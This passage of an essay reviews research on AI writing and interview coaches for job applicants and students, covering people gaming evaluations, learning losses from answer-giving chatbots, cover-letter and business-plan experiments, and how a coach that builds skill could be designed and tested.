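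A second measure can also encourage people to improve rather than game the evaluation. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's main example, a teacher grades students on a test and on homework. An hour of studying adds 2 points to both scores. An hour spent cheating on the test adds 3 points to the test alone, and an hour spent copying homework adds 3 to the homework alone. If only one score counts, gaming it raises the grade more than studying does. But if the two count equally, an hour of studying raises the final grade by 2 points and an hour of gaming raises it by only 1.5. If points rise in proportion to effort, studying raises the grade most as long as neither score makes up more than two-thirds of it.

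Whether a teacher can get a student to study depends on how quickly gaming can replace an hour of studying. Here the student needs 40 minutes of cheating and 40 of copying to get the same two scores, so studying is quicker. If gaming earned 5 points an hour, she would need only 24 minutes of each and could use the remaining 12 to raise her scores further. She would then never study, whatever formula the teacher applied to the two scores. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this holds in general. They also prove the reverse, that if gaming can't replace the desired effort more quickly, some weighted sum of the features will make people choose that effort. So if no weighted sum works, a more elaborate formula won't either, and the evaluator has to change what he measures.

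AI can put an employer in that position by making one measure faster to game. Suppose an hour of practice also adds 2 points to the analyst's letter, because it gives her something to write about, while a chatbot can add 20 points an hour. She can match the gains from an hour of practice with six minutes on the letter and 40 minutes on interview scripts, so practice isn't the best use of her time however the employer weights the letter and interview. If follow-up questions cut scripting to 1 point an hour, practice raises her score the most as long as the letter counts for less than a tenth of it. This example is too pessimistic, because a real letter can only get so good. After a few minutes the chatbot could no longer improve it, and she would spend the rest of her ten hours on whatever most improved her interview score.

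The model assumes that people know which activities are rewarded. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) drops this assumption and also covers pass/fail decisions, where people only want a reasonably high chance of passing. Both changes make the model more like hiring. An applicant who wrongly believes that interviewers reward memorised answers will keep memorising them, and a coach with better information could correct her. But employers shouldn't rely on keeping their criteria secret. Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that people can work out a rule by watching the decisions it produces, and that secrecy favours insiders.

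### What students could do once the AI was gone

Even a coach that encourages its users to practise may not teach them much. The clearest way to find out is to test them without the AI. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports such a test with nearly a thousand high school mathematics students.

The working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* describes four 90-minute sessions at a school in Turkey in autumn 2023. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, then students worked on practice problems and sat a closed-book exam with similar problems. Some classes practised with only their books and notes. Other classes also had one of two AI tools: GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which used the same model but was instructed to give hints instead of answers. Teachers had supplied GPT Tutor with the correct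 solutions and common mistakes.

The table gives average scores out of 100. Each AI group's score is the average of the group without AI plus the estimated effect of the tool.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28 | 32 |
| GPT Base | 42 | 27 |
| GPT Tutor | 65 | 32 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%, although the margin of error on the exam figure runs from about 3% to 30%. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores and made no clear difference to exam scores. Its safeguards therefore prevented most of the harm, but the students' much better practice scores did not lead to any measurable gain in learning.

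Bastani and colleagues think students did worse on the exam mainly because they had used GPT Base as a crutch. The students' most common message was "What is the answer?" GPT Base answered correctly only about half the time, but its faulty reasoning on a practice problem did little to explain how much worse students did on the matching exam problem. A current model would get these problems right, which would remove one cause of harm but make copying more tempting. The practice scores also counted towards students' grades, so the school was rewarding copying, an incentive problem like the one in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model.

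Students who used GPT Base didn't realize they had learned less, and those who used GPT Tutor overestimated how well they had done on the exam. Both tools narrowed the gap between strong and weak students during practice, but the gap returned to its usual size in the exam. An evaluator who saw only the assisted work would have underestimated the differences between students.

### Why cover letters came out differently

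Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Coach not crutch*, got the opposite result with cover letters. They ran three experiments with more than 7,000 people recruited online. Everyone first had a short lesson on five principles of professional writing, such as keeping it short and making it easy to navigate. In the first experiment, people rewrote a bad cover letter with an AI tool that applied the principles at once, rewrote it alone, or skipped practice. Everyone then rewrote a new letter without AI, with copying and pasting disabled.

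The other two experiments compared the tool with feedback from professional editors, with a Google search for tips and examples, and with just reading a letter the AI had rewritten. The table shows how the unaided letters differed in quality.

| Practice | Compared with | Difference (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| AI tool | No practice | 0.47 |
| AI tool | Practice alone | 0.38 |
| AI tool | Google search | 0.46 |
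| AI tool | Editors' feedback | 0.20 |
| Reading an AI rewrite | Practice alone | 0.37 |

People who practised with the tool typed about a quarter as much as those who practised alone, yet they learned more, and their lead was just as large a day later. Reading one AI rewrite worked as well as using the tool, so the gain seems to have come from seeing a good example.

The measure of quality probably favours the AI. GPT-4o graded the letters on the same five principles that the tool followed, while an editor with 25 years' experience may have had other ideas about what makes a letter good. People who chose which of two letters deserved an interview found no difference between the AI group's letters and the editors' group's. In the first experiment, they preferred the AI group's letters to those of people who had practised alone, but only by 54% to 50%. The participants also worked on letters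 written by the researchers, so they learned to present somebody else's experience, which is easier than finding the right episode in their own.

The contrast with mathematics has two possible explanations. Lira and colleagues point out that a rewritten letter shows the principles at work, while the final answer to a mathematics problem often doesn't show the method. The AI tools also replaced practice of different value. A day after the first experiment, people who had practised alone wrote no better than those who hadn't practised at all, so the AI tool replaced an exercise that was teaching them almost nothing. The Turkish students' ordinary practice evidently taught them something, because they did worse when GPT Base replaced it.

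This suggests that a coach should show an example when an applicant doesn't know what good work looks like, and withhold one when she has to learn a method by using it. She might need only one good letter to understand the format, but seeing a clean spreadsheet won't teach her how to clean one.

### Two ways to use the same tool

Users can also come to rely on a good coach instead of learning from it. Yao cites several experiments in which the effect of AI depended on how people used it. Among software developers learning a new programming library, AI lowered quiz scores on average. Those who asked it for explanations still learned the library, while those who had it write or debug the code scored far lower. The developers chose how to use the AI, so curiosity may explain why some learned more.

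In a three-month experiment with patent lawyers, AI improved the drafts they wrote with it. On a later task without AI, only the senior lawyers beat the control group. Junior lawyers did no better on average, but more of them did either well or badly. AI can thus narrow the differences in assisted work while the differences in what people can do alone grow, which is uncomfortable for employers. Fourie predicts this pattern for researchers who let AI do the thinking that would have trained their judgment. The pattern didn't appear among the Turkish students, so it may take months to develop or depend on how much freedom people have.

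In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) gave people logic puzzles before, during and after a period with AI help, and varied the cost of each request. People asked for help more often when it cost less. Those who asked did worse once the help was removed, and predictions based on their assisted scores overestimated how they would do alone. Greater independent effort was associated with larger gains in ability. The researchers assigned the costs, but participants chose whether to ask, so some of these differences could reflect who needed help. Still, a coach could discourage requests in a similar way, for instance by making users wait or attempt an answer before it gives a second hint.

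### Practising interviews with AI

There is much less evidence for interview coaches. *PolyInterview* (Wen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that reads a user's CV and the job post, interviews her aloud and bases follow-up questions on her answers. This is the right sort of practice for an interviewer who asks probing questions. The paper reports 1,564 sessions on 101 accounts and finds that the questions usually suited the job, but these figures don't show whether anyone became better at interviews.

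Other studies report how people felt or came across. In *Virtual Interviewers, Real Results* (2025), participants said that AI mock interviews for technical jobs made them less anxious and more confident. That may help a nervous candidate, but the students with GPT Tutor were more confident than their exam scores justified. *Changes in Emotional and Vocal Expression in Job Interview Simulations* found that students' faces and voices showed more joy after chatbot practice. The paper notes that this is not direct evidence of better communication or success in interviews.

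An older trial, described in the review *The use of virtual reality and augmented reality in psychosocial rehabilitation*, measured job offers. Smith and colleagues randomly assigned 32 people with schizophrenia or a related disorder to usual care or to ten hours with a simulated human resources manager. The software used speech recognition and scripted feedback but no LLM. Trainees did better in role-played interviews afterwards, and their odds of a job offer within six months were nearly nine times those of the control group. The control group had only 11 people, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, and the review rates the trial at high risk of bias.

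The benefit may also come from practice of any kind. *Vocational Training in Virtual Environments for People With Neurodevelopmental Disorders* reviews training for several job skills, including interviews. Virtual training beat no training in all four comparisons, but beat another form of training in only one of four. The other three showed no significant difference, which is still encouraging if software makes practice cheaper.

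The most ambitious recent experiment used business plans. In *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI*, Globerson, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) tested Vantage, a Google system, at summer entrepreneurship camps for school students. The students worked through tasks such as auditing a start-up's costs with AI teammates, which might suggest a flawed product or state something false to test whether the students checked it. The teammates never did the tasks for the students, and afterwards the system gave them feedback supported by quotes from what they had said. The control group did the same tasks alone on worksheets and could use any ordinary AI tool.

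Students with Vantage scored 67.6% on their final business plans, and the others scored 60.5%. The sample was only 52 students, so the true difference could be anywhere from about zero to 14 points. Those assigned to Vantage completed fewer than half of the six tasks on average. Students who did more tasks wrote better plans, though they may have been more diligent to start with. Globerson and colleagues don't say that students wrote the plans without AI, so the result can't be treated as a test of unaided ability. Still, it suggests that a tool that argues with its users can lead to better plans than one that does what they ask.

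### What a better coach would do

Suppose the graduate goes back to a chatbot for her next application, and its makers have designed it around these findings. Before any drafting, it asks when she last had to work with data she didn't trust, and she describes the stock count. It asks what was wrong with the figures, how she found out, and which part of the work was hers. She then writes a paragraph herself. The chatbot corrects two prepositions and otherwise leaves her sentences alone, but it marks the word "led" because she has just said she shared the work with a colleague. When she asks it to add forecasting, it asks whether she has ever done any. She hasn't, so it leaves forecasting out and offers her a practice exercise.

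Before the interview, the coach asks about the same episode, listens to her answer and tells her what is missing. It shows her one example of a good answer about somebody else's job, then has her try again. In the following week it gives fewer hints, and in the last session it gives none.

Researchers have tested some of these features, mostly one at a time and often in other settings.

| Feature | Evidence so far |
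|---|---|
| Ask for real experiences before drafting | Proposed |
| Tie each claim to evidence from the user | Proposed |
| Refuse to invent experience | Proposed |
| Correct errors without replacing content | Tested in hiring, with software older than ChatGPT |
| Show a good example | Tested for cover letters, with an unaided test |
| Give hints instead of answers | Tested in mathematics, where it prevented harm but added no learning |
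| Give feedback on the user's own attempt | Tested in related tasks, mostly with AI still available |
| Withdraw help over time | Proposed |

The case for asking applicants first is that a chatbot can't supply their reasons or memories, which is probably why ChatGPT helped so little with the motivation sections of the Dutch students' letters. Fourie argues for the same order in research, with authors writing their own account before they delegate the language. He worries that someone who starts from a generated draft will edit it instead of asking whether it is the right account, but he acknowledges that nobody has tested this on scholars. Lira and colleagues mention research in which people learned more when they tried by themselves before using AI than when they used AI first.

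Tying claims to evidence mainly protects the application's reader. The coach could keep a list of what the user has told it and check every sentence of the application against it. The coach couldn't tell whether the user was lying, but it would stop adding false claims that she never thought of and might not notice. An employer who received the list with the application would also know what to ask about.

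Some of the evidence for feedback comes from an advertising experiment that Yao cites. An LLM that commented on people's own drafts improved non-experts' ads, while one that wrote the first draft made experts' ads worse. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, a study of AI-supported mentoring for disadvantaged students, also credits a design that banned substitute answers and focused on strategy and reflection. Neither study shows that job applicants would learn the same way.

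Withdrawing help is the least certain feature. If a coach stops helping too early, a beginner gets stuck, but if it never stops, there is no way to tell whether she has learned anything. Monthly subscriptions make withdrawal harder, because the company loses a customer when she no longer needs the coach. Some organisations have goals other than keeping subscribers. Work Shift's *New AI tool aims to even the playing field of career advice* describes Coach, a tool from CareerVillage. Its originator, Chung, had watched teenagers in a San Jose library try a chatbot and found that they didn't know what to ask. Coach therefore builds lessons into the conversation, on the principle that people have to learn to do career work themselves. The design is sensible, but the article describes no trial of it.

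### How to test a coach

A higher acceptance rate among a coach's users doesn't show that the coach improved them. Three other measurements can separate the possible effects. The table assumes that the supervised test measures the skill the job needs, and that the handicap doesn't affect it.

| Effect of coaching | Application score | Supervised test of job skill | Evaluators' accuracy | Later job performance |
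|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflates the score | Rises | Same | Usually falls | Same |
| Removes a handicap | Rises | Same | Rises | Same |
| Improves ability | Rises | Rises | About the same | Rises |

The first measurement is an unaided test on a new task, preferably weeks after the coaching ended. Lira and colleagues showed that a person who has learned to write a tidy cover letter will write a better one without AI, but this skill doesn't make her a better analyst. A test of an interview coach should therefore include a sample of the job as well as an interview. It should also compare the coach with an ordinary chatbot, which most applicants would otherwise use.

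Such trials need to be bigger than most so far. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, researchers need about 400 people in each group. A trial with groups of 36 and 16 people, like the one with Vantage, has that chance only if the true difference is at least about 0.84 standard deviations.

Researchers also have to measure evaluators' accuracy across a whole pool of applicants, because a coach can help its users displace better candidates. They could randomly assign some pools to write without AI, some to use an ordinary chatbot and some to use the new coach. All applicants would also take a supervised test, whose results the evaluators wouldn't see. If evaluators' ratings matched those results more closely in the coach pools than in the chatbot pools, the coach would be giving them better information than the chatbots applicants use now. Comparing the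 coach pools with the pools without AI would show whether the coach was better than no AI help. A coach could pass this accuracy test and still fail the first test if it made people's abilities easier to see without improving them.

Later performance is the hardest to measure. Inflated scores overpredict how well coached hires will do, but often only slightly. In the Israeli entrance-test example, the shortfall was about 0.12 standard deviations, and a study would need about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Few employers hire that many people for one kind of job, but a recruiter as large as the one in the Philippine interview experiment could run a study that large.

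### Would applicants use it?

An applicant who needs a job may well choose the tool that gets her one over the tool that teaches her more. Learning can also be unpleasant. A quarter of the Vantage users who answered a survey said they didn't enjoy it at all. Fourie cites an experiment in which people relied less on wrong AI advice when the interface made them think about it, but they disliked having to think. An honest coach is also at a disadvantage in résumé screening, because a false claim can raise a matching score as much as a true one.

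Practice carries over from one interview to the next. An hour of scripting for one employer adds 3 points to one interview, while an hour of practice adds 2 points to every interview for that kind of job. Over ten such interviews, the practice adds 20 points. Studying beat cheating in Kleinberg and Raghavan's classroom example for the same reason. An applicant who expects a long search therefore has a selfish reason to prefer a coach that builds skill, but someone whose only interview is tomorrow does not.

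Scripting may also succeed less often than applicants expect. In *Using AI to prepare for academic interviews*, Kamerlin and Ratcliff (2025) draw on their experience of selecting faculty, postdocs and graduate students to suggest that relying too much on AI preparation can hurt a candidate's chances. They can't know how many candidates scripted their answers well enough to go undetected, so their experience is better evidence that bad scripting fails than that scripting fails in general.

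Gatekeepers could offer the coaching themselves. They know what they are looking for, and they can give every applicant the same help, which distorts a ranking less than help that only some people have. In Belgium, the universities' free information sessions were associated with larger gains than paid tutoring was. But coaching from a gatekeeper isn't always good. Freelancer.com supplied the one-click letter writer that Cui and colleagues studied, and it made letters less useful to employers on the platform. Applicants may also hesitate to show their weak first attempts to a tool that belongs to the company judging them, unless the company keeps those records from its recruiters.

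A gatekeeper can do more by changing its own questions. Suppose the medical equipment distributor gives all applicants a practice spreadsheet and a coach that won't solve it for them. At the interview, it asks them to explain what they find in a new spreadsheet with different errors. Applicants could still have another chatbot solve the practice version, but they would gain little from it, and the company wouldn't need to know which coach they had used.
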